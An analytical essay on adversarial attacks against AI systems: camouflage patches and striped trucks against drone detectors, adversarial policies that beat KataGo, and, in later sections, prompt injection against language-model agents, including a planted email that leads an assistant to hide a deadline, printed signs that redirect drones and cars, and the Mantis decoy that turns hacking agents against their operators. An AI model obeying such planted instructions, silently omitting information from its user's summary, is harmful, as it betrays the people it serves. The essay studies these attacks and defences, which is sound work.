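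The best-known object from this period is a 3D-printed turtle. Athalye's team used its new method to compute a surface pattern that would make an image classifier label the turtle a rifle. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the classifier did so in most cases, even from different angles. The experiment showed that an attacker can cause a chosen error with a physical object, not only with an image file. It is weaker evidence about attacks on an opponent, because the team chose the classifier, used its parameters, and did not test the turtle from a moving aircraft.

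Tencent's 2019 tests on a Tesla came closer to field conditions because the target was a car on sale, with its own cameras and software. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) describes two of them. In one, a pattern hidden in an image on a television screen set off the windscreen wipers. In the other, slight changes to the lane markings led the car into the lane for oncoming traffic, which is alarming partly because the changes were so small. However, the researchers could take their time studying the car, and they chose the stretch of road.

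### Patches seen from the air

Armies mostly want to find vehicles from above, and here the best recent tests give mixed results.

Woo and Lee used full-size cars. They optimised patterns against YOLOv3, an older but widely used object detector, which they had tuned to find cars in overhead images. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. They printed the patterns on coated paper and tried two arrangements, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof and three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. They filmed three cars in sun and shade, some parked and some moving, from a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres.

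In computer tests, the strips worked better than the roof sheet, cutting the detector's confidence by 86 percent compared with 73 percent. In the street, the roof sheet worked better. It lowered the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level, while the strips lowered it to 43 percent in one test and 75 percent in another. Seen from the drone, a roof sheet lowered confidence to 21 percent of normal in one shaded test but only to 75 percent in one sunny test.

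These are the most favourable recent results for the attacker, with two qualifications. First, a fall in average confidence doesn't necessarily mean the detector missed the car. The detector reports a car when its confidence exceeds a threshold set by the deployer, and that can happen in many frames even when the average is low. Second, some of the effect may not come from optimisation. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's accuracy from 56 to 20 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6, so most of the loss came from having a strange rectangle on the roof.

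Shrestha and colleagues made that comparison throughout their study, testing an unoptimised decal of the same size alongside each patch. Against four object detectors in simulation, their patches succeeded in only 3 to 7 percent of cases, and the team attributes between half and nine tenths of that success simply to the presence of a decal. Any patch's success rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how often a plain decal succeeds.

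They also printed their decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each with and without it, from distances equivalent to flight heights of 12 to 49 metres. The decal failed in all 21 pairs that matched the simulated heights, but the sample is small. If the true success rate were 12.1 percent, the simulated figure the team compares it with, 21 straight failures would still happen about 7 percent of the time (0.879²¹). The trials show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 13.3 percent for models on a driveway or indoors. The decal worked once, in a closer shot that the team excluded because it fell outside the simulated range.

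### RAND's case against hiding with patterns

Zhang and colleagues had already filmed a similar test from a drone in 2022. In their scenario, an enemy tries to hide a valuable object from American surveillance. Cameras, radar and radio interception feed AI systems, software combines the findings, and people check whatever the systems flag. The study considers only changes to the physical world, because an enemy who broke into the network to alter the data directly could also do worse things there.

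Researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote site with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They put patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route, and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the three detection models. The patches cut detection to nearly zero when pasted digitally into images. In the real footage, they confused the models only at low height, for example by making them detect one Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working. Surveillance aircraft may fly at 25,000 feet and look sideways from 250 kilometres away. The researchers concluded that patterns would have to be at least the size of football fields to work at such distances, which is too large for any vehicle to carry.

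The researchers also argue that even if a patch fooled the detector in 99 percent of frames, video at 30 frames a second would still contain a correct detection every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track a vehicle. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fools one will probably fool the next, and the detector could lose the vehicle for longer stretches. Still, an attacker who wants to hide has to fool the detector continuously.

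The study's other main argument is that an enemy usually has easier options. In a test on software that recognises speakers by voice, a computed perturbation cut accuracy from 82 to 70 percent. Adding ordinary static cut it to 56 percent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate by a tenth, which listeners could not notice, cut it to 32 percent. The comparison is unfair to the computed perturbation, which was designed to fool transcription software, but the simpler methods require no knowledge of the model.

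In a radar test, the researchers simulated a one-foot-wide metal reflector on each vehicle, and a detection model's accuracy score fell from 57 to 32. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, the score recovered to 56. They also considered reflectors a poor way to hide, since bright spots on a radar image attract attention. They recommend combining sensors because a printed pattern would not affect radar or radio interception, but they warn that combining them badly can be dangerous. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier path each time.

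The study gives weaker support to the claim that attackers need a great deal of inside knowledge. In a test with small images, an attacker with full knowledge of a classifier cut its accuracy from 73 percent to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and guessed the design wrongly, still cut it to 18 percent. The researchers suspect that this second attack did so well because the attacker's data closely resembled the defender's, which might not be true of an enemy's data. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on military models.

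### Does later work change the verdict?

Woo and Lee's roof-sized patterned sheet worked at 40 metres and sometimes at 60, above the height at which RAND's patches failed. The two results need not conflict, because how well a camera resolves a pattern depends on how much ground each pixel covers, not on height alone. A sharper camera or a longer lens makes the vehicle easier to find, but it also makes the pattern easier to resolve. RAND's remedy is to train a model that recognises targets from very few pixels, so that the pattern is blurred away while the vehicle is still recognisable.

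RAND also described adversarial attacks as limited to one kind of sensor, a limit researchers have since tried to overcome. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a patch designed for detectors that use both visible light and infrared. No comparable work has closed the gap between a roof patch at 60 metres and an aircraft 250 kilometres away. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) still holds that attacks from academic papers may fail in real situations, and that ordinary hacking is often more practical for anyone who can get access to the AI system.

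The larger change is in warfare. RAND assumed distant surveillance, but small attack drones now fly right up to their targets, into the range where patterns have worked in tests. RAND also did not study decoys. A decoy has to fool the system only long enough to draw a strike or waste an analyst's time, so the argument about 3.3 seconds doesn't apply.

### Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks

In 2023, pictures showed car tyres lying on the wings of valuable Russian military aircraft, puzzling observers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered an explanation in 2024, which the broadcaster RFE/RL recalled in June 2026. She said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, and called it a "classic unclassified example" of concealment. A long-range missile that compares sensor images with stored ones might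 have the same difficulty. But Moore gave no error rates and named no weapon, and her remark does not prove that the tyres ever saved an aircraft.

Around the beginning of June 2026, pictures showed Russian military trucks painted with bold black-and-white stripes, and later one with swirls. Ukraine was then attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front with drones that included the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, the Hornet's operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack by itself. The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships, but that paint was meant to make human observers misjudge a ship's course and speed.

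Two specialists told RFE/RL that the stripes could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy said that patterns missing from a detector's training data would affect its performance. Developers also have reason to keep military detectors narrow, so that one trained to find military buses doesn't also find school buses. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas thinks the paint may be more effective than many people realise, but only until developers retrain the model.

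Sceptics point to the role of human operators. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. Lrytas (2026), in *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“*, quotes the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, which expected the stripes to have at most a slight psychological effect and said an operator using a thermal camera might not notice them. Analysts cited by DarikNews in *Русия използва камуфлаж от Първата световна война срещу украинските дронове* say bright stripes may make a truck easier for a human operator to find.

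Both sides could be right about different moments in an attack. If software searches the video and flags possible targets, stripes might keep a truck off the operator's list. They would help much less after the operator has selected the truck, because the drone then only has to follow an object it already has in view. How much the stripes matter depends on how much searching the software does, and neither army has published that information.

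Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone used a model to compute the stripes or the placement of the tyres. These measures are better described as putting a vehicle outside the training data than as adversarial examples in the strict sense. Someone painting stripes needs no surrogate model, only a guess about what the training images left out, and doesn't know what error, if any, the stripes will cause.

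Control tests show that unoptimised changes can still have an effect. In Woo and Lee's digital test, the random pattern produced most of the effect. A plain grey square that Shrestha and colleagues put on simulated vehicles defeated one model in 8.2 percent of cases, compared with 12.7 percent for their optimised printable patch. Neither experiment tested stripes over a whole truck, so the results make the Russian idea plausible but don't show how well it works.

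Battlefield figures do not show whether the patterns work. Lrytas reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but that total does not separate striped trucks from plain ones. Even a lower hit rate for striped trucks would be hard to interpret, since crews might paint the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, or drive them differently.

### A chain of chances

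A physical attack can have a fair chance at every step and still usually fail, because a single failed step defeats it. To use invented numbers, suppose a pattern has a 0.8 chance of surviving printing, distance and light. It has a 0.5 chance of transferring to the enemy's model, which is not the one the attacker optimised against, and a 0.6 chance of being in view at the right moment. If each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the attack's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 24 percent.

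The same calculation helps interpret the published tests. Woo and Lee, and RAND in its drone trial, gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, which sets the second chance to 1. In this example, that would double the result to 48 percent. If the test also kept the pattern in front of the camera throughout, the result would be 80 percent.

If each encounter were independent, a truck would have a 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6 percent, chance of escaping two drones. But drones of the same type probably run the same model, so a pattern that transfers to one transfers to the other. The 0.5 chance of transfer then counts only once, and the chance of escaping both is 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.48, or about 12 percent. An army that uses several different models makes it harder for one pattern to fool all its drones.

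Whether a 24 percent success rate is worthwhile depends on what the pattern costs and how much harm discovery would do. A truck crew can paint its vehicle for almost nothing, so it benefits if the paint works a quarter of the time and does not make the truck easier for people to spot. A commander hiding a headquarters cannot accept discovery three times out of four and would do better to put it under a roof.

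## How can one learning system make another behave badly?

Paint on a truck stays the same whatever the drone does next. An opponent that moves and reacts can keep changing what the target system sees, and a learning program can discover by trial and error which actions make the target fail. Training of this kind produces an adversarial policy, which beats one particular opponent with legal moves. (A policy, in this field, is the rule by which a system chooses its next action.)

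### Training against a frozen target

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Adversarial Policies*. They froze a trained system so that it stopped learning, then trained an attacker against it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that earned a reward. The attacker got a positive reward at the end of a game it won and a negative one if it lost or drew, with no reward for playing well in general.

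Freezing the target makes the problem much easier. Let s be the current situation, a the attacker's action, b the target's action and T the rule that gives the next situation. A frozen target chooses b from s by a fixed policy π, so the attacker faces a new rule in which only its own action matters:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

Because the target is frozen, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker must be able to observe the target's behavior as often as it likes, but it doesn't need the target's parameters. Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen target realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then stop changing it.

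### Strong on average, easy to exploit

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a good record doesn't protect a player. Suppose a player chooses rock 40 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 30 percent. Against an opponent who chooses at random, the player breaks even on average. Against one who always plays paper, the player loses with rock, draws with paper and wins with scissors, for an average score of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 per game. No number of games against random opponents would reveal this weakness.

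Exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent can win from a player than it would if both sides played perfectly. Perfect play in rock-paper-scissors wins nothing on average, so this player's exploitability is 0.1, and that of a player who mixes the three moves equally is zero. An opponent who always plays paper beats this player on average but would lose every game to scissors, so beating someone is weak evidence of skill.

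Nobody can calculate exploitability for a game as large as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but training an attacker gives a lower limit on it. If the attacker wins, the target is at least that exploitable. If it loses, a better attacker might still win.

Many strong game programs learn by self-play, in which a program plays copies of itself. In idealised versions, the program ends up unexploitable. In practice, a program and its copy can share a weakness that neither exploits.

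### Robots that fall over

Gleave and colleagues tested the method in a physics simulator, on robots that competed at sumo, penalty kicks, and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

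A normal blocker won 47 percent of games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86 percent without standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. To check the cause, the team replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker 99 percent of the time, though it lost to the normal blocker more often than before.

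An opponent's strangeness alone does not explain the falls. Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1 percent of games at running and sumo, though they won 30 to 50 percent at penalty kicks. This result is clearer than the one from the vehicle patches, where a plain decal produced much of the effect.

The attack did not work against every target. A sumo wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games, but two others lost to it less often than to normal opponents. The attack did even worse against four-legged robots. The researchers suggest that an attacker with fewer joints has less influence on what the target sees, but a four-legged body is also harder to knock over, and they compared only two body types.

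Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10 percent. The team then repeated the attack on the retrained runner. The new blocker used a more ordinary tactic, tripping the runner by lying in its way, and won at least as often as the first had against the original runner.

### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots were clumsy by human standards, so their failures might only have reflected their general weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked a much stronger system in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their target was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Its strength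 depends on the number of positions, or "visits", it examines per move. The researchers estimate that it surpasses the best humans beyond 128 visits.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has that much access. The attacking program searched ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It would have learned little from losing every game, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more.

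The first attacker lured KataGo into passing too early, then passed too, which ended the game and gave the attacker a win on points under the scoring rules that computers use. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

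The second attacker, trained against the patched version, found a worse weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about a million games and 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, although a version that had used 7.6 percent was already winning 94 percent of the time.

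Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. The original lost 97 percent of its games at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but the original still lost 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on expensive home equipment.

The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website. As in rock-paper-scissors, KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker.

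The attacking program won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, did much better with the same attack after studying the program's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo bot on a public Go server, and beat it again after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He probably did better against Leela Zero because he understood the attack and could adapt it, while the program still chose its moves as if its opponent would reply like KataGo.

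Pelrine's games on the public server are the closest this research has come to an attack in the field, because the team did not run the bot he played. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals practised with it, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before a learning program found it.

### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting about one training game in a thousand from positions where the ring trap was already under way, as the project's page on *Early adversarial training* describes. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits against a network from May 2023.

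Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was the KataGo developer's own method, applied to later networks. For the second, the team trained an attacker and then trained KataGo against it, repeating this for nine rounds. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. They tried this because KataGo's developer suspected that the original type judged groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large rings.

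| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trap positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trap positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
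| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. The share in the last row is large mostly because the team trained its transformer for a small fraction of the time that KataGo was trained.

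The defences made attacks harder. The fresh attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. But the defences also weakened the program. After nine rounds, the hardened version lost 66 percent of its games to the undefended network it had started from.

KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, yet it kept losing to variations on the same trap. The variations look much alike to a person, and an amateur can escape all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring first. The transformer's defeat suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, and propose training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried methods of that kind in the fighting game Street Fighter, and measured exploitability by freezing each agent and training an exploiter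 against it. Most of the resulting agents were harder to exploit than one trained only in single-player mode, but the methods still struggled to produce an unexploitable agent. The figures above do not cover the newer KataGo networks that volunteers have trained since May 2024.

### Attacks through a market

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends adversarial policies from direct opponents to neutral third parties that share the target's surroundings. It also criticises an earlier attack on teams of cooperating agents, in which the attacker controlled one team member. Making one member act at random severely raised the team's failure rate, so the loss of a teammate could explain much of the attack's damage.

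In financial markets, trading programs read the order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell at each price, so anyone who places an order changes what the other programs read. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) used this to attack models that trade on the book. The attacker could add orders only in whole numbers, and an order could stay on the book and affect later readings. The researchers built a simple market simulation that tracks these effects, so a program could compute the most damaging orders from the model's gradient.

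*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) studied a more powerful attacker, who can alter the data stream. The attacker adds one small universal perturbation that pushes a trading bot towards an action the attacker has chosen. The attack worked on three prediction models with real stock data, including when the attacker had no knowledge of the model.

Both results come from simulations that replay old market data. They cannot show how other traders would have reacted to the planted orders, or how often someone would have accepted them and left the attacker holding unwanted shares.

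### Feedback between automated systems

In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks attributes a series of past flash crashes, or sudden market falls, to runaway interactions between automated traders. He does not describe the crashes as attacks, and he notes that markets have since adopted rules to limit the effects.

A simple model shows how such a fall can grow. Suppose the price drops by 1, and the automated selling that follows pushes it down by a further g, which triggers more selling and a drop of g², and so on. If g is below 1, the total fall is:

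1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

With g = 0.5 the price falls by 2, and with g = 0.9 it falls by 10. At g = 1 or more, the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as a halt in trading. Each program's selling adds to g, so the market could crash even if every program passed its own tests. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list such feedback loops among the dangers of systems that adapt to one another, and complain that developers still test AI systems in isolation. An attacker would only have to cause the first drop, but it could not control where the fall stopped, and its own programs might be selling too.

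Danks asks whether military systems could fall into similar loops, which would risk escalation, but he gives no case in which this has happened. He worries more specifically about software that sifts surveillance data for commanders. A person in charge of a weapon may notice that the software has made an absurd mistake, but nobody can check all the data that surveillance systems collect. If a sensor does some of the sifting itself, it may not keep the original image for someone to look at.

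### Without a million games

An army cannot play a million games against an enemy's air-defence system. Even against the rock-paper-scissors player, an opponent who only watches the results needs about 200 games before the extra rock stands out from chance by two standard errors, and exploiting it then gains a tenth of a point per game. A real enemy may notice the probing or change its system long before an attacker learns enough to exploit it.

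Some methods need less contact with the target. Chao Wang (2022) assumes in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that attackers generally lack the target's training environment, and describes an attack on Atari-playing programs that does not need it. But that attack changes what the program observes, which an opponent in the field can seldom do directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that trains no attacker and instead searches for situations in which a policy fails. This is quicker, but the user must still be able to run the policy in those situations.

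The remaining route, which Pelrine took, is to find a weakness in a system the attacker can run and use it against a related system the attacker cannot. This worked in Go because the programs had learned in much the same way and the trap was simple enough for a person to learn. The rules of Go are also public and exact, so practice games were identical to real ones. To rehearse against a drone controller, an attacker has to build a stand-in for it and simulate its surroundings, and an error in either can produce a trick that works only in rehearsal. The attacker's own program won about one game in twenty against unfamiliar opponents. Losing a game on a Go server does no harm, but a failed attack in a war could mean losing an aircraft.

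The owner of a system has none of these difficulties, but needs a lot of computing power. In the nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

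## What changes when the target reads instructions in ordinary language?

Attackers needed about a million games to find moves that would mislead KataGo, but an attacker targeting a language model can start by writing an instruction in plain words. The model may follow the instruction if it reads it while working for someone else.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. If a company builds an e-mail assistant on such a model, the assistant's software joins the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the e-mails into one sequence, with markers showing where each part begins. The markers are also tokens, and the model processes them with the same parameters as the rest. Nothing in the design stops a sentence in an e-mail from influencing the output in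 the same way as a sentence from the user.

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart, for example by sending a database the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model receives both in one sequence and has to infer which parts are instructions. Developers train their models to rank the user's instructions above anything in a document, but this only makes a model less likely to obey the document. Banning models from following any instructions in documents would not work either, because users often want a model to act on what it reads, such as the steps in a manual. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that such attacks will probably never be ruled out completely, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

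### From planted text to a wrong action

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material the model will process instead of prompting it directly. The most exposed targets are agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a mail program or a web browser.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* A user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mail. The attacker has already sent the user what looks like an advertisement but contains a passage meant for the assistant. The assistant's mail tool returns the inbox, including the advertisement, and all of it becomes part of the model's input. The model then outputs a request to mark a different message, about a contract deadline, as read. The mail program carries out the request because it comes from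 the assistant. The assistant writes a summary that leaves out the deadline, and the user sees nothing unusual.

The attack succeeds only if every step works. A filter might remove the passage, the model might not follow it, or the mail program might ask the user to confirm the change. Only the confirmation request still helps once the model has followed the passage's instructions.

### How planted text differs from altered pixels

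The image attacks in earlier sections mostly relied on a gradient from the target or a surrogate. Text attacks seldom need one. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, cite recent work that found gradient-based methods less effective on larger and newer models. An attacker can instead use trial and error, learning only whether each attempt worked. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. One template, which framed the exchange as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

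Attacks also transfer differently. With images, a surrogate works best when it resembles the target. In the competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who cannot reach the target would therefore do well to practise on the most resistant model available. The comparison included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, though, and attacks did not always work again even on the model they had first fooled.

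People can read planted text, unlike an adversarial perturbation, so they may notice the attack. This weakness matters less when the user has an assistant to avoid reading everything. Attackers can also write in a language that bystanders don't know, or use formatting that hides the words on a screen but leaves them in the file.

The harm depends on what the system can do. A misled image classifier returns a wrong label. A planted sentence can at worst make a language model with no tools return wrong or misleading text, but the same sentence could make an agent delete files or send out passwords if it has access to them. An agent that can write to other agents may also pass the sentence on. The deployer limits the possible damage by deciding how much access to grant.

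### Printed signs that redirect drones and cars

An attacker can also deliver text through a camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language models that choose actions for drones and cars. Their attacker could only place a readable sign in the camera's view. The attacker did not know the model's parameters, but knew the deployer's instructions to it and could query it beforehand.

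Manually designed signs often failed. A driving system at a crossing with pedestrians ignored a one-word sign telling it to go, but obeyed the same word in different colours. So the team automated the search. A language model proposed short commands, received the target's response to each, and proposed more until it had ten. A second program then tested combinations of command and colour on a set of images, kept those that worked on the most images, and sampled similar ones.

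The researchers tested three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing, and the sign was on the crowded roof. In the second, the driving system DriveLM chose an action based on camera images into which the researchers had digitally inserted a sign. In the third, the drone-tracking program CloudTrack looked for a particular police force's car, and a civilian car carried a sign with the force's name. The table shows the share of cases in which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, on images that the search had not used.

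| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL2.5, a small open model, often made the attacker's preferred mistake even without a sign, so in the driving task the sign raised the rate of that mistake by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign but was easier to redirect with one. The researchers attribute this to its better reading, which would mean that its greater capability made it more vulnerable.

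The landing task was also run in a flight simulator, where the view changed as the drone moved. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. When a sign described the debris-strewn roof as safe, the drone landed there in 92 percent of runs.

For a physical test, the team parked one small robot car in front of another and photographed the scene from the second car's camera, in different positions and light. GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in 4 percent of cases without a sign, 88 percent with a printed sign on the front car, and 93 percent with a sign beside it. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 17, 54 and 42 percent. In one answer, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision but then took the sign to mean that the way was clear.

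The comparison without an attack had no sign, so it cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of a strange sign in the scene. The computer tests suggest that the words matter most. Badly chosen words in optimised colours redirected GPT-4o in 6 percent of landings and never in the police-car search. The driving result was less clear, because a random phrase from the list worked 58 percent of the time.

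Letters probably hold up better at a distance than the fine patterns that failed in RAND's drone trial, because a camera needs only enough pixels to make out a word. But the method does nothing against a drone whose detector cannot read, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Making the system ignore all text is the obvious defence, but it would cause other accidents, since a car has to obey a road worker holding up a sign. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission, which is much harder than detecting text.

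### Planting text for an attacking agent

Hackers can use agents as well, and an agent that attacks a computer has to read what the computer sends back. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) notes that a defender can influence the agent only through those replies. In its early experiments, agents ignored long warnings that the attack was immoral and illegal.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, had more success with Mantis, a system that sets up a decoy next to the computer's real services. The decoy might be a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with an obvious flaw. When an agent breaks into it, Mantis adds text to the reply that is invisible on a person's screen. This text presents the defender's instruction as the last step of the break-in. That worked better than telling the agent to forget its orders, because the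 agent was already trying to finish the job.

Mantis can respond with either a counterstrike or a tarpit. In the counterstrike, the agent runs a command that gives the defender control of the machine hosting it. In the tarpit, the agent explores an endless tree of fake folders with promising names. Mantis can list thousands of folders at each level, which raises the attacker's bill because commercial models are priced by the amount of text they process. None of the agents left the tarpit after entering it.

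The researchers ran three publicly available hacking agents, built on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice machines, ten times for each set-up. They chose machines with very easy flaws to give the agents a good chance of finding the real weakness before the decoy distracted them. Without Mantis, the agents broke in at least six times out of ten in every set-up, and usually nine or ten. With Mantis, they succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, and the defender achieved its aim in about 95 percent of runs. Most of the defender's failures occurred when an agent made a mistake attacking the decoy and moved on to the real service.

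One objection is that Mantis may attack a harmless agent. Pasquini and colleagues treat a break-in at the decoy as evidence of malice, which is sensible but isn't proof. A security firm's agent might be testing the network with the owner's permission, and an anonymous login is normal on some public file servers. Mantis can also hide a hint in the decoy's opening message to make it more tempting, and every visiting agent receives that hint before it has done anything wrong. If Mantis traps a harmless agent in a tarpit, the agent's operator loses some money, but if it strikes back, it breaks into an innocent party's computer.

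The counterstrike could also escalate a conflict. Attackers often work from computers they have taken over, so the defender may seize a machine that belongs to a hospital or to another state, whose officials would see only an intrusion. The researchers acknowledge that hacking back raises legal and ethical problems, and they kept their experiments on isolated machines. They note that a careful attacker can run the agent in a sealed environment, where seizing its machine achieves little. They regard the tarpit as the more general method.

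### Advising a commander

Some military decision-support systems now include language models. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how such a system might combine intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. They add that Anthropic's Claude is reportedly part of one such product, Palantir's Maven Smart System.

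An enemy can write some of the material that these systems read. It can post on social media, send messages it expects the other side to intercept, or leave files on a laptop it expects to lose. Planted documents can bias the advice of a finished system, without any corruption of its training data. They might contain lies, such as a false report of troop movements. Human analysts fall for lies too, so they have long checked sources against one another. Unlike a lie, an injected instruction can change how the model treats documents the enemy did not write. For example, it might lead the model to discount every report from one district. An analyst who then checked the sources behind each recommendation would find them genuine and have no reason to look for the reports the model left out.

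The human decision offers some protection, especially against absurd advice, since the operator can refuse to strike a school. But an enemy may only need to move a real target from first place on the list to fifth. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the system has already shaped the choice by the time a person sees it, that operators tend to trust such systems too much, and that time pressure leaves little room for checking. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), legal scholar Jonathan Kwik writes that an adversarial prompt against a decision-support system does not cause harm directly, because the operator makes the decision. He asks whether the law should consider how reasonable it was for the operator to follow the advice, and leaves the question open.

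The enemy cannot see the ranked list, so it may never learn whether the model read the planted text or whether the text worked.

The public evidence comes from civilian work. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks that plant text in the source documents a model uses to write compliance papers. The attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 percent on GPT-4o and 89.7 percent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Claude almost never followed text that tried to override its instructions, and attempts to suppress information worked 5 percent of the time. The documents were synthetic, and the study did not check whether the papers were correct without an attack.

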